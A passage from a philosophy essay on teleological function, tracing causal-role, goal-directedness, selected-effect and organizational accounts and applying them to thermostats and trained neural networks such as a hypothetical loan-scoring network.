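Human preferences alone are not enough to set the standard. Garson remarks that he would like his hands to have retractable metal claws, but his hands are not defective for lacking them. He thinks a preference matters only if we can reasonably expect the part to satisfy it, and such expectations rest on what hands usually do, which leads back to statistics and the past. Conley can reply that a part must have a function before it can fail at it, and claws do not help to explain anything that people's bodies can do. But we need a way to limit the list of conditions as well as a way to choose the standard. If the list can include "surgeons have fitted claws", a hand does have a capacity to extend claws, though of a very low kind.

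The analysis itself can supply part of the standard for failure. Someone who sets out to explain how the system keeps the room warm *whenever the power is on* has already specified when the system is supposed to succeed. The contact's privileged capacity is then the one the system needs under those conditions, and a contact that works only if it is also cleaned falls short of it. This standard doesn't depend on the thermostat's past or its maker's purpose, so it would also apply to an accidental double of a patient with heart failure. Millikan says that nothing about such a double could be defective, but a cardiologist who wanted to explain how a body supplies its tissues without medication could say that the double's heart was malfunctioning and treat it accordingly.

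A standard of this kind depends on what the investigator chose to explain, just as functions do on Cummins's account. Millikan would not accept it as a norm, since a different investigator could choose a different standard and be equally correct. A goal that belonged to the system itself, such as an organism's survival, would leave the investigator less choice. We could use such a goal without relying on the system's history only if we could identify it from what the system does now.

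## From the functions of parts to the goals of systems

We can't use Cummins's definition to identify a system's goal, because it applies to any capacity somebody wants to explain. The heating system analyzed earlier can keep a room between 19 and 21°C. It can also register how cold the day has been, since the heater uses about 24 kWh in a day when it is 0°C outside and about 36 kWh when it is −10°C. To explain either capacity, we have to say how the strip, the contact and the heater affect one another. The definition gives us no reason to say, as most people would, that the system is for warming the room and not for recording the weather. The measures of explanatory interest don't help much, because they rank explanations rather than capacities, and both explanations score reasonably well.

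### Functions without goals

Cummins did not think that functions depend on goals. He argued against Hempel's view that a part's function is its contribution to the "proper working order" of the whole. Cummins replied that being in proper working order just means being able to perform one's functions properly. Theories like Hempel's therefore lead to the regress described earlier, in which a part has a function only if the whole has one, the whole has one only if something larger does, and so on.

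Hempel could stop the regress by saying that an organism is in proper working order when it is alive and healthy. But some salmon die as a result of reproducing, and nobody concludes that their sex organs have no function. Cummins considers a better formula, on which a part's function is its contribution to the organism's capacity to maintain its species. This gives the right answer for salmon, but Cummins thinks it still falls short. If maintaining the species is a function of the organism, we still need an account of what that means. If it isn't, the formula identifies which effects biologists call functions without explaining why.

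The pigeons that no longer gain anything by flying are a counterexample to the formula. Cummins contrasts them with freshwater protozoans moved to the sea. We would probably say that the protozoans' contractile vacuoles had lost their function, because they would no longer be expelling excess water. The pigeons would still be flying, so enabling flight would still be a function of their wings, even if flying made the species less likely to survive. We would stop analyzing the wings this way only if they stopped working as wings, as an ostrich's have.

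The argument shows that we can ascribe functions without first identifying a goal, but not that systems have no goals. If a goal is something other than a function, the regress does not arise, because the series can stop at the first system that has a goal. The difficulty is defining a goal without mentioning functions or purposes. Anyone who wants to keep Cummins's account ahistorical must also define it without mentioning the past.

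### Control by feedback

One influential attempt to explain the goals of systems began during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried unsuccessfully to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think about purposeful behavior in terms of negative feedback.

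Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed classifying behavior by what an observer can record from outside. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behavior active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's behavior is not active, because its energy comes from the thrower. Active behavior is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its behavior is not purposeful, because its hands do not move toward any final condition. Reaching a goal is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, so the torpedo is purposeful in itself. A gun is not, because it can be fired at random.

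The torpedo uses negative feedback, since its distance from the target controls what it does next. But a machine that uses feedback to follow a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

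"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may" be interpreted as directed to a goal, and admits that this is vague. The paper is also inconsistent about whether purposeful behavior needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require signals from the goal, but it also classifies as purposeful a frog's strike at a fly, which is too quick for any signal to correct. It therefore seems better to treat feedback as one way of pursuing a goal and to define the goal by a pattern that feedback often produces.

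### A test for goal-directed systems

Later writers, including the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Nagel in 1961, described such a pattern. Nagel, as Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls a system's behavior *plastic* with respect to a state if the system can reach that state from different starting points or by different paths. The behavior is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from that state. Nagel's example is the amount of water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys remove water faster if the animal drinks a lot, and the muscles release more water into the blood if it sweats.

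But a marble in a bowl seems to behave the same way. It ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, and it returns there if we push it. A pendulum is similar, and Taylor had already used one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* to criticize the 1943 paper. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, therefore also required the variables controlling the system to be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

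Nagel illustrates this with the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms keep an engine's speed steady by controlling the flow of steam to it. The engine's speed and the spread of the arms depend on each other only because somebody connected the governor to the engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

We can write the test as a procedure:

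1. Decide what belongs to the system and choose a candidate state, describing it without mentioning purposes.
2. Start the system in different conditions and see whether it reaches the state.
3. Disturb the system and see whether something else changes to bring it back. Record how large a disturbance it can handle.
4. Disconnect the parts and see whether the disturbance and the compensating change can now vary separately. If a law of nature still ties them together, the system fails.
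5. If the system passes, call the state its goal, and give the range of conditions over which this holds.

For the heating system, the candidate state is a room temperature between 19 and 21°C. When it is 0°C outside, a room that starts at 10°C reaches 19°C in a little under two hours, and a room that starts at 25°C cools to 21°C in about 50 minutes. If someone opens a window and heat loss rises by half, the heater runs for about 75 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The heater has limited power and cannot cool the room, so the system can keep the room in this range only if the temperature outside is between about −21 and 21°C. If we disconnect the strip from the contact, whether the heater is on no longer depends on the room temperature. The system therefore passes, and its goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21°C in those conditions.

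For the marble, the candidate state is lying at rest at the bottom of the bowl. It reaches this state from anywhere inside the bowl, and returns to it after any push too weak to send it over the rim. But there seems to be nothing to disconnect, because at any point on the side of the bowl, gravity and the slope determine the force that pulls the marble back. On Nagel's view, the marble therefore fails the fourth step.

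Bedau replies that we can disconnect the marble's parts by breaking the bowl. The marble can then lie anywhere on the table with no force pulling it back. The link between its position and that force depended on the bowl, just as the link between the engine's speed and the governor's arms depended on how someone had connected them. So the marble should pass the fourth step if the governor does.

Other versions of the condition do no better:

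- Suppose a system needs at least two independent variables. This lets in a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature.
- Suppose it needs two independent forces that restore the state. This lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.
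- If the disturbance and the restoring force must be fully independent, most systems that really are goal-directed fail, because they work by matching one to the other.

Requiring a complicated connection between them doesn't help either. Bedau imagines an elaborate pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum does.

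### What the marble lacks

The 1943 idea of active behavior suggests a better fourth step. We could require that some part of the system respond to the departure from the state and control energy that the disturbance did not supply. When the room cools, the cooling bends the strip, but the heat that warms the room comes from the electricity supply. The energy need not come from inside the system, since a soaring bird steers itself using rising air. The marble fails this test because our push up the side of the bowl supplies the energy that brings it back. The elaborate pendulum also fails because, although the traffic changes its length, no part of it detects how far the bob has swung and uses a separate supply of energy to bring it back.

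This version still includes some odd cases. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a warmer climate speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. The amount of carbon dioxide affects how much of the sun's heat the Earth retains, so the climate may pass the test, though few people would say the Earth has the goal of staying at a certain temperature.

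Bedau thinks that such systems lack a goal because their behavior does not benefit anything. A woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs, and people benefit from a steam engine that runs at a steady speed, but nobody need benefit from a marble in a bowl. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move in the same way, but its movements would help the animal keep its balance. Bedau thinks the movements would then have a goal-directed quality. A thing can benefit only if it has interests of its own, as even a plant does. The whirlpool in a draining bath has no interests, so the water it needs to continue is not good for it.

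This explains why we hesitate over the marble and the climate, but it is a poor test of what a system will do. A heating system may keep warming an abandoned house for years. If its goal depends on benefiting someone now, it lost that goal when the last resident left, even though it still responds to the weather exactly as before. If its goal depends on what such systems usually do for people, we have to look outside the system to identify it.

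Another option is to accept that the marble has a goal to a slight degree. Nagel allowed goal-directedness to come in degrees, depending on the range of disturbances a system can handle. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have since developed an account on which a thing is goal-directed because it sits within a larger "field" that directs its behavior without fully determining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an embryo, in which a gradient of gene expression directs the cells. Wherever a cell strays, it is still within the field, which explains how its behavior can be both plastic and persistent.

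McShea and Babcock intend the account to cover nonliving systems as well. In 2025 the philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas objected that it is too permissive to make sense of purpose in living things. Nagel similarly worried that if every system that settles into equilibrium counted, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly all processes and no longer distinguish anything. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree softens this objection, because we can still say that a mammal is far more goal-directed than a marble. But the field account is hard to apply to a thermostat with a dial. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the system settles, even in the same room and weather, so what fixes the temperature is at least partly inside the system.

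### Missing, rival and unreached goals

If signals from its goal guide a system, it is unclear what guides the system when the goal does not exist. A torpedo may search a stretch of sea that contains no ships, and people have looked for chemical elements that turned out not to exist. In these cases no signals come from the goal and no paths lead to it, so feedback and plasticity both seem to be missing.

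The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. Getting out seems to be the dog's goal even if nobody ever opens the door. We can't define having this goal as being such that the dog would leave if the door opened. If it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay, although it had been trying to leave a moment earlier. Adding "unless its goal changes" would make the definition circular.

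Simple machines are easier to deal with. When it is −30°C outside, our heating system runs all the time and the room never gets above about 10°C. A 2 kW heater without a thermostat would behave the same way. The two would differ only if the weather changed. At 0°C, the thermostat would hold its room between 19 and 21°C, while the other room would warm to about 40°C. We can know this without waiting for the weather to change because we know how the strip and the contact work.

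Functional analysis is therefore useful here even though it does not identify goals by itself. It can show what a system would do in conditions that never arise, without reference to what the system is trying to do. Nobody has nearly as complete an analysis of a dog, which is one reason its goals are harder to identify. Koons (1998) offers a more general definition of purpose that also depends on present organization. It removes the history from an account like Wright's, so that a system's purposes depend only on its internal organization and on general facts about causality and chance.

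In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that a feedback system is guided by a representation of its goal, which can exist even when the goal does not. In a thermostat, the dial's position would represent the target temperature. Critics object that a thermostat has no mind and so cannot literally represent anything. But we can keep the useful part of Adams's proposal without settling whether the dial represents anything. Its position determines where the temperature would settle, as we can confirm by turning it. It still has this role on a day when the room never gets warm enough.

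A harder problem is that the same behavior may fit several goals. While the heating system keeps the room between 19 and 21°C, it also keeps the strip at that temperature and the liquid in a wall thermometer at a certain height. We can try to separate these by changing one without the others. If we put the thermometer in a glass of ice, the heater does nothing to raise the reading, so the reading is not the goal. If we put a lamp next to the strip, making it five degrees warmer than the room, the strip stays between 19 and 21°C while the room settles between 14 and 16°C. By this test, the system's goal was the temperature of the strip even before we added the lamp.

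The owner would say that the thermostat is failing because somebody put a lamp in the wrong place. Bedau points out that, on this approach, the goal of any defective system is whatever wrong state it persistently maintains. In other cases we may not be able to separate the candidate goals, because no change that the system can detect affects one without the other. There may then be no fact about the system's present workings that makes one of them the goal.

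### Functions as contributions to a goal

If we can identify a system's goal, we can use it to limit the number of functions. In 1976 Boorse proposed that a thing performs a function when it contributes to a goal of a goal-directed system. A soldier's pocketbook that stops a bullet by luck *performs* a function, but it would *have* that function only if it stopped bullets regularly. Adams gave the example of the moon, which causes the tides but does not have the function of causing them, because the tides don't contribute to the goal of any system that the moon belongs to.

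This rules out many of the functions that critics of Cummins find absurd, but it leaves open which goal to choose. A bird that eats insects contributes to its own survival, to that of its species, and perhaps to keeping the number of insects steady. This restriction also does not separate functions from lucky benefits. McLaughlin (2001), in *The Dispositional View*, notes that Nagel accepted that every effect of a part counts as a function if it contributes to some goal. Boorse accepts that holding up glasses would become a normal function of noses if most people wore them.

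Other versions of the account specify the goals instead of giving a test for identifying them. In 2017 Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini defined functions as stable contributions to the goals of organisms. Every organism has some of these goals, such as survival, while others require the ability to want things. An artifact has a function because it contributes to the goals of the organisms that use it, so a heater can have a function without being part of a machine that has its own goal. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues for a newer account of this general kind. It raises the familiar objection that selected-effect accounts deny functions to useful new traits, and it describes problems in earlier accounts that explained the pursuit of goals in terms of goal-directed systems.

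Bigelow and Pargetter's theory makes an organism's survival in its natural habitat the only goal that matters in biology. For them, a trait can have a function even if it never gets the chance to perform it. Their example is the bee's sting, which most bees never use. They compare functions to fitness, which also depends on how likely an organism is to survive, not on whether it does.

The theory conflicts with Cummins over the pigeons. Once the new conditions counted as their natural habitat, flying would not help them survive, so enabling flight would not be a function of their wings. The theory also seems to imply that alerting doctors is a function of heart sounds. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sounds are an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would exist whether or not doctors listened, so perhaps a more careful version could exclude such contributions. McLaughlin still considers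 the theory "genuinely profligate in ascribing functions", even compared with Cummins's.

### Systems that maintain themselves

An organism's survival seems less arbitrary as a goal than a room's temperature, because the organism stops existing if it fails. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) build on this idea in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, defining functions as causal relations that form a closed loop within a self-maintaining system. As on Goldwasser's account, the heart's pumping qualifies because it brings oxygen to the heart itself. The loop explains why the heart is still there. It also sets a standard for the heart, which is to do what the organism needs from it to stay alive.

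A candle flame also maintains itself, because its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that it burns. To exclude such cases, the account requires a system to be differentiated, with distinct parts that make distinct contributions. Critics reply that a more detailed description of a flame would also reveal distinct contributions. If they are right, whether a system has functions depends partly on how much detail we choose to include in describing it, and the account was supposed to avoid that sort of dependence on the investigator.

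Reproduction raises a different problem, because a salmon's sex organs do nothing to keep the salmon alive and so seem to have no function in a loop that contains only that salmon. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to organization that lasts from one generation to the next. Salmon eggs and sperm then have a function because they help to continue an organization that includes both parents and offspring.

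In 2016 Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued that this makes the account historical. If a salmon has sex organs because its parents' organs produced offspring, then the organs are there because of what earlier organs did, as in Wright's account. The objection is convincing for reproduction but less damaging for the heart, which can help keep itself alive within minutes, without ancestors. A version of the account that appeals to what the heart has already done to maintain itself still refers to the past, though only the recent past. If the account appeals instead to what the heart tends to do, it would apply to an accidental double such as Swampman from the first heartbeat.

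Hardly any ordinary machine would qualify. A robot vacuum cleaner comes closer than a thermostat, because its wheels carry it to a charging station, where it gets the energy to turn them. But the wheels would not decay if it stopped charging, and when they wear out, somebody else has to make new ones. To qualify, a machine would have to produce and replace the parts that keep it going, as an organism does. The requirement concerns the machine's organization, so being made of metal would not disqualify it. A factory whose robots rebuilt one another and obtained their own energy and materials might have functions and goals in this sense, even if an ordinary robot with the same arm did not.

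### What a functional analysis needs

A system need not maintain itself to have goals. The thermostat doesn't, yet it passes a reasonable test for having a goal. We can use the same test to decide when something a system can do is also its goal.

To attribute a goal to a system, we need evidence that it would reach or keep the goal state from various starting points and despite disturbances, and we should state how wide both ranges are. The functional analysis should identify what responds when the system leaves that state and how the response brings it back. We also need to distinguish the goal state from others that usually accompany it. The heating system's capacity to register the cold does not meet these requirements. If we connect a 100-watt porch light to the heater's electricity meter and leave it on, it adds 2.4 kWh a day, which makes the weather look two degrees colder, and the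 heater does nothing to correct the reading.

A goal identified in this way helps us predict what the system will do, but it may not be the goal that anyone wants the system to have. If a lamp warms the strip, the heating system still reaches its own goal while its owner is cold in a 15°C room. To say that the system is failing, we need a separate standard, and for a household device the obvious source is the people who made it or use it.

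## What fixes function in devices and trained networks

The people who make a device and the people who use it may want different things from it. A manufacturer makes a tire for a car, and a family later hangs it from a tree as a swing. If the tread has worn away, the tire no longer meets the manufacturer's standard but still works as a swing. For trained neural networks, the training history is another possible standard, because training shapes a network's parts without anyone deciding what each part should do. A function might therefore depend on the maker's intention, the user's practice, the training history or, as Cummins proposed, only on what a part can now contribute to the whole.

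### Makers, users and plans

Cummins's accidental sundial is a fallen stone that local people use to tell the time. Although nobody made it, Cummins thinks it has a function, and he suggests in a footnote that regular use may give it one. On this view, if he regularly sharpens knives on a stone, sharpening knives is its function. This allows more functions than his official definition, which sets aside what people intend. The two agree about the sundial, because an explanation of how local people tell the time would have to mention the stone's ability to cast a shadow.

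The maker's intention seems more important for things that somebody designed, though it may affect what people call them less than we expect. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a psychological theory that Chaigneau and colleagues tested in 2004 with short stories. In one story, Jane ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth against another spill. The theory predicts that Jane's reason for making the object will affect whether people call it a mop, but will have little effect once they know exactly what the object is like.

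Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, argues that a capacity is not enough for a technical function. Kroes starts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's treatment of words like "soluble". If we put a lump of something in water and it dissolves, it is soluble. If we put it in water and it does not dissolve, it is not soluble. Kroes then tries the same pair of rules on "copying machine":

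- If we install and operate a thing according to its instructions and it produces copies, it is a copying machine.
- If we install and operate a thing according to its instructions and it does not produce copies, it is not a copying machine.

Both rules fail. Almost any bureaucracy that follows its own procedures produces copies of documents, but it is not a copying machine. A copying machine with a paper jam is still a copying machine, even though it produces no copies. By contrast, it makes no sense to call a lump that stays solid in water soluble but out of order. Kroes concludes that functions involve a norm that ordinary capacities lack. For example, we can call a car good or bad, but not an oxygen molecule.

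The bureaucracy example is a stronger objection to Carnap's rules than to Cummins, who claimed only that ascribing a function is *partly* ascribing a capacity. The paper jam is an instance of the familiar problem of malfunction, and Conley's answer works here too, since the machine can still copy once somebody removes the paper. But we can know that a machine could copy under some conditions without knowing that it ought to.

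Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, philosophers of technology, look for the missing norm in how people use an object. In their theory, a use plan is a series of actions, some involving the object, meant to achieve a goal. The plan for a copier is to load the paper, lay the page face down and press the button. Roughly, people can ascribe a capacity to an object as its function if they have good reason to believe that the object has that capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. The people who devise the plan must also pass it on to those who follow it. Designers usually devise it, but users can too, as somebody must have done with the fallen stone.

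The theory requires a justified belief about what the object can do, but that belief may be false, so a copier that arrives broken can still have the function of copying. The theory also includes part of Cummins's account, since the belief that a plan works because of what the object can do is a small causal-role analysis.

### Parts that nobody designed

A person can follow the plan for using a copier without knowing what is inside it, but somebody usually does know. The engineer who put in a roller, for example, had a reason for it. With a neural network, engineers choose the layout, the training data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then sets the connection weights.

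Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that scores loan applicants with a network called SmartCredit. The network has 10 layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 connections whose weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. The bank turns down an applicant called Lucie, who gets a score of 550. The bank can tell her that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases to bring its scores closer to those of human assessors. But when she points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. With different training data, the same program might have learned to estimate people's political views.

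A drastically simplified network shows how training sets a weight. Suppose the old assessors gave every applicant 630, except for applicants from one district, who got 550. The network predicts a score of 630 + *wd*, where *d* is 1 for applicants from that district and 0 for everyone else. The weight *w* starts at 0. For an applicant from the district:

- squared error = (630 + *w* − 550)² = (80 + *w*)²
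- slope of the error = 2(80 + *w*), which is 160 at the start

Training moves *w* against the slope, here by a tenth of the slope's size. The first step takes *w* to −16, which lowers the predicted score from 630 to 614, and the second takes *w* to −28.8. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining difference between the prediction and 550, so after 20 steps the prediction is within one point of 550. No engineer decided that the network should mark down people from the district, and an engineer who never examined the weight might not know that it did.

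In a 2024 article, "Do opaque algorithms have functions?", Hurshman drew a general conclusion from this sort of ignorance. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, Hurshman argues that the parts of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. Use plans seem to lead to the same result. The bank's plan is to enter an applicant's details, read the score and lend if it is high enough, but nobody at the bank has any belief about what the unit in the middle contributes. On this view, SmartCredit could have a function even if none of its units did.

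### Training as selection

Even if nobody intended the parts to do anything, training might have given them functions. Cummins pointed out that a part of a designed device is there because the designer believed it would work, not because it does work. Training comes closer to satisfying Wright's formula. In the simplified network, the weight ended up at about −79 because marking down the district reduced the error at every earlier step, and nobody had to believe it would.

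Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, and say that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error. They note that mutations are random while training adjusts weights to lower error, but they do not think this difference matters, because both processes make it clear what counts as pursuing the goal normally or abnormally. Another difference is that ordinary training repeatedly revises a single network instead of choosing among rivals. A theory of function that required competing variants would not cover such training, but many selected-effect theorists already accept that learning can give functions to states of a single animal's brain.

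Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière build a theory of meaning on this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which appeared in its final form in 2026. They ask whether a language model that has learned only from text can have internal states that are about things in the world, or whether people merely read such meanings into its output. A state is about something, on their view, if it meets two conditions:

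- It carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Text can satisfy the information condition because the people who write it live in the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because of what others have said or written. The selection condition is meant to allow for error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not an error. A state can misrepresent something only if its function is to represent that thing.

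Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model to give better answers. If judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely, then internal states persist because they help the model give true answers. Whether these states succeed therefore depends on how the world is, as well as on which words tend to follow which. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, since something can have a function without always performing it well.

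They are more cautious about the earlier stage, in which a model only learns to predict the next piece of text. The immediate function of the whole model is then prediction, but some of its states may have the further function of tracking the world, if that is an efficient way to predict. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which learned to encode the positions of the pieces. But games have strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold for ordinary text only in limited domains.

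Grindrod (2024) objected that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a language model's output means anything, since it is not what makes these models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the quality of a system's output is separate from its meaning, because many simple organisms have internal states with content. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that the important question is how representations connect to things in the world, but thinks they have not answered it.

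The selection view has an awkward consequence for SmartCredit. Suppose one of its units lowers the scores of people from the district, as the weight does in the simplified network. Training favored this because it brought the scores closer to those of the old assessors. If that fixes the unit's function, the unit is performing its function perfectly. But if people from the district repay their loans as reliably as anyone else, the bank would regard the unit as a fault.

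### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes an account that agrees with the bank. ("Metasemantics" is the study of what makes something mean what it does.) It defines deployment functions at two levels:

- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A part has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

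If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

The definition for parts is a reply to Hurshman, because it does not require anyone to know what a part does. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater, partly because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but the paper argues that forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because this was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

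This is very close to Cummins's own definition, except that people's purposes determine which capacity of the whole matters.

The paper gives three demands that an account of function in AI systems should meet:

- **Normativity.** There must be something that the system and its parts are supposed to do, so that they can malfunction.
- **Misrepresentation.** A part whose job is to carry information about something must be able to get it wrong.
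- **Explanatory relevance.** The account must suit the purposes of interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks in order to predict failures and improve performance.

It concludes that deployment functions meet all of them, while etiological functions lack explanatory relevance. Cummins functions lack normativity, because a part that stops making its usual contribution merely has a different causal role.

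Taken literally, though, the definition for parts has the same difficulty. A part that no longer does F contributes nothing by doing F, so it has no such function to fail at. The paper avoids this by referring to a part's "characteristic" contribution, but we then need a standard for what is characteristic. For occasional errors, what the part usually does is a good enough standard. If a unit that normally responds to late payments responds to Lucie's record, which contains none, the response is an error. A unit that has never worked needs another standard, such as what the corresponding unit does in other copies of the network.

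The definition for systems also allows one system to have conflicting functions. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters gives it the function of writing them. The parts of the model that make it refuse such requests contribute to the developer's purpose and obstruct the swindler's, and the definition gives no reason to put the developer's purpose first. Counting only established uses, as Cummins's remark about regular use suggests, would not exclude fraud if enough swindlers used the chatbot for it.

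### Correctness without a specification

Even when everyone agrees on a network's purpose, it may be hard to say what would count as fulfilling it. An ordinary program is correct if it meets its specification. Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe argue in "From coding to curing" (2023) that we cannot judge deep networks this way. What a network does depends much more on how its developers select and prepare the data, which Angius and Plebe call "curing", than on the code that trains it. They think we should judge a trained network by experiment.

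There is no list of correct SmartCredit scores for people who have never applied before. The bank can only test the scores by lending to, say, a thousand people who score above 700 and seeing how many repay. If 30 of them default, the bank may be satisfied, since nobody expected the scores to be infallible. If 200 default, nothing inside the network has necessarily broken. Every multiplication may be correct, and the network would give the same applicants the same scores again. Cleaning a thermostat's corroded contact restores the device to the way it worked before. But SmartCredit may have no better earlier state to restore, so its engineers have to find which parts contribute to the bad scores and change them.

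### Whether a causal role can supply a norm

The four candidates meet the three demands to different degrees:

| What fixes the function | Normativity | Misrepresentation by a part | Explanatory relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | Yes, for the whole system | Only if the maker's purpose extends to parts nobody planned | High while people use the system as its maker intended |
| User's practice | Yes, but users may disagree | Yes, given a standard for the part's contribution | High |
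| Training history | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| Present causal role | Only relative to a chosen task | Only relative to a chosen task | High |

Deployment functions combine the first two rows, and the Roman concrete argument is what extends them to parts that nobody planned.

I think training history is more relevant than *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* allows. Predicting failures is one of the purposes the paper mentions, and a network's history often helps predict them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites work by McCoy and colleagues showing that the statistics of the training data strongly shape what language models do. An engineer who knows that SmartCredit learned from assessors who marked down one district knows where to look for failures. But this only makes history good evidence of what the parts do.

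Critics are right that a bare causal-role account offers no norm. We could describe everything that SmartCredit's units contribute to its scores without implying that the network ought to treat the district differently. The unit that marks down the district has a function if we analyze how the network matches the old assessors, but not if we analyze how it predicts who will repay, because the unit makes those predictions worse. Cummins's definition gives no reason to prefer either analysis.

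A supporter of Cummins can still distinguish between a thing that does something badly and a thing that fails to do what it ought to do. The philosopher Beth Preston had argued that it makes no sense to say that a tire *ought* to be able to serve as a swing, because tires were not selected for that. Kroes replies that a tire can still be a good or a bad swing, and that an orange crate can be a bad chair because it is dangerous to sit on. To make such judgments about a network, we need only a task and a measure of success, which are enough to identify errors and decide which units to change.

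If we also want to say that the network *should* perform the task, we have to refer to what people want from it. This seems acceptable for a device, since nothing in a thermostat makes 20°C the right temperature for a room. A norm based on the network's training history would also depend partly on people, rather than on the network alone, because the programmers chose the training cases and the measure of error.

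In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the best theory of meaning for artificial networks may be quite different from the one for animals. They still expect it to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which internal states have content, and help predict what happens when we change those states. Causal-role analysis is well suited to predicting the effects of such changes, but it can explain error only if something else specifies the system's task.

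### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose a clerk at the bank copies SmartCredit by typing its weights into a blank network with the same layout. The copy gives each applicant the same score as the original, and nobody could tell from the weights which network had been trained.

On the causal-role account, corresponding units in the two networks have the same functions relative to the same analysis. This is true even if the bank leaves the copy switched off, since a part need not be active to have a function. The networks themselves may have different functions if they are parts of different larger systems. If the marketing department uses the copy to decide who should receive brochures, the copy has a function that the original lacks.

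If users' practice fixes function, the copy has no function until somebody uses it. If the maker's intention fixes function, the copy's function depends on what the clerk or the bank intended. A copy made as a spare for SmartCredit would have SmartCredit's function from the start, but one that the clerk made only to practice typing would not.

The training view has more trouble with the copy, which has never been trained. Millikan's definition helps, since it extends to copies that exist because earlier things did their job. A spare that the bank wanted because SmartCredit worked would qualify. The theory has to cover such copies, since companies usually train a model once and then run many copies of it. But the copy the clerk typed as an exercise would not qualify, because SmartCredit's success played no part in its creation. A defender could reply that the *pattern* of weights still exists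 because of training, whatever the clerk's motives. But functions would then depend on the history of a list of numbers rather than that of the network containing them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider networks whose weights match a trained model's by coincidence rather than by copying. In one case, a new network's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They say its states are about nothing, as other philosophers have said of Swampman's, because there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a little further training would begin to change this. In another case, a model that has only learned to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as one that was also fine-tuned. Its states may have some content from learning to predict, but they lack any content the other model's states got from fine-tuning.

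These verdicts are consistent, but they would be little use to an engineer. Suppose both models answer that Canberra is in New Zealand. By these verdicts, if the fine-tuned model's grasp of such facts comes from fine-tuning, its internal states have misrepresented the world, while the lucky model's identical states have not. Yet an engineer who traced the answer to certain weights in one model would find the same weights in the other and could repair both the same way. On the deployment account, the answer is an error in both models as soon as people use them to answer questions. The bare causal-role account explains equally well how each model produces the answer, but it gives no reason to call the answer a failure until someone wants to know where Canberra is.

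## Finding causal roles by experiment

SmartCredit's engineers cannot look up what each unit does, because nobody decided what the units should do. On the causal-role account, they can find out by studying the network as it is now. Biologists do something similar when they delete a stretch of DNA from mice to see what the mice can no longer do. The accuracy of this method is hard to check on animals, since nobody knows the right answers in advance. But engineers know how a microprocessor works, so we can try the method on one and see whether it identifies the parts' actual functions.

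### Removing transistors one at a time

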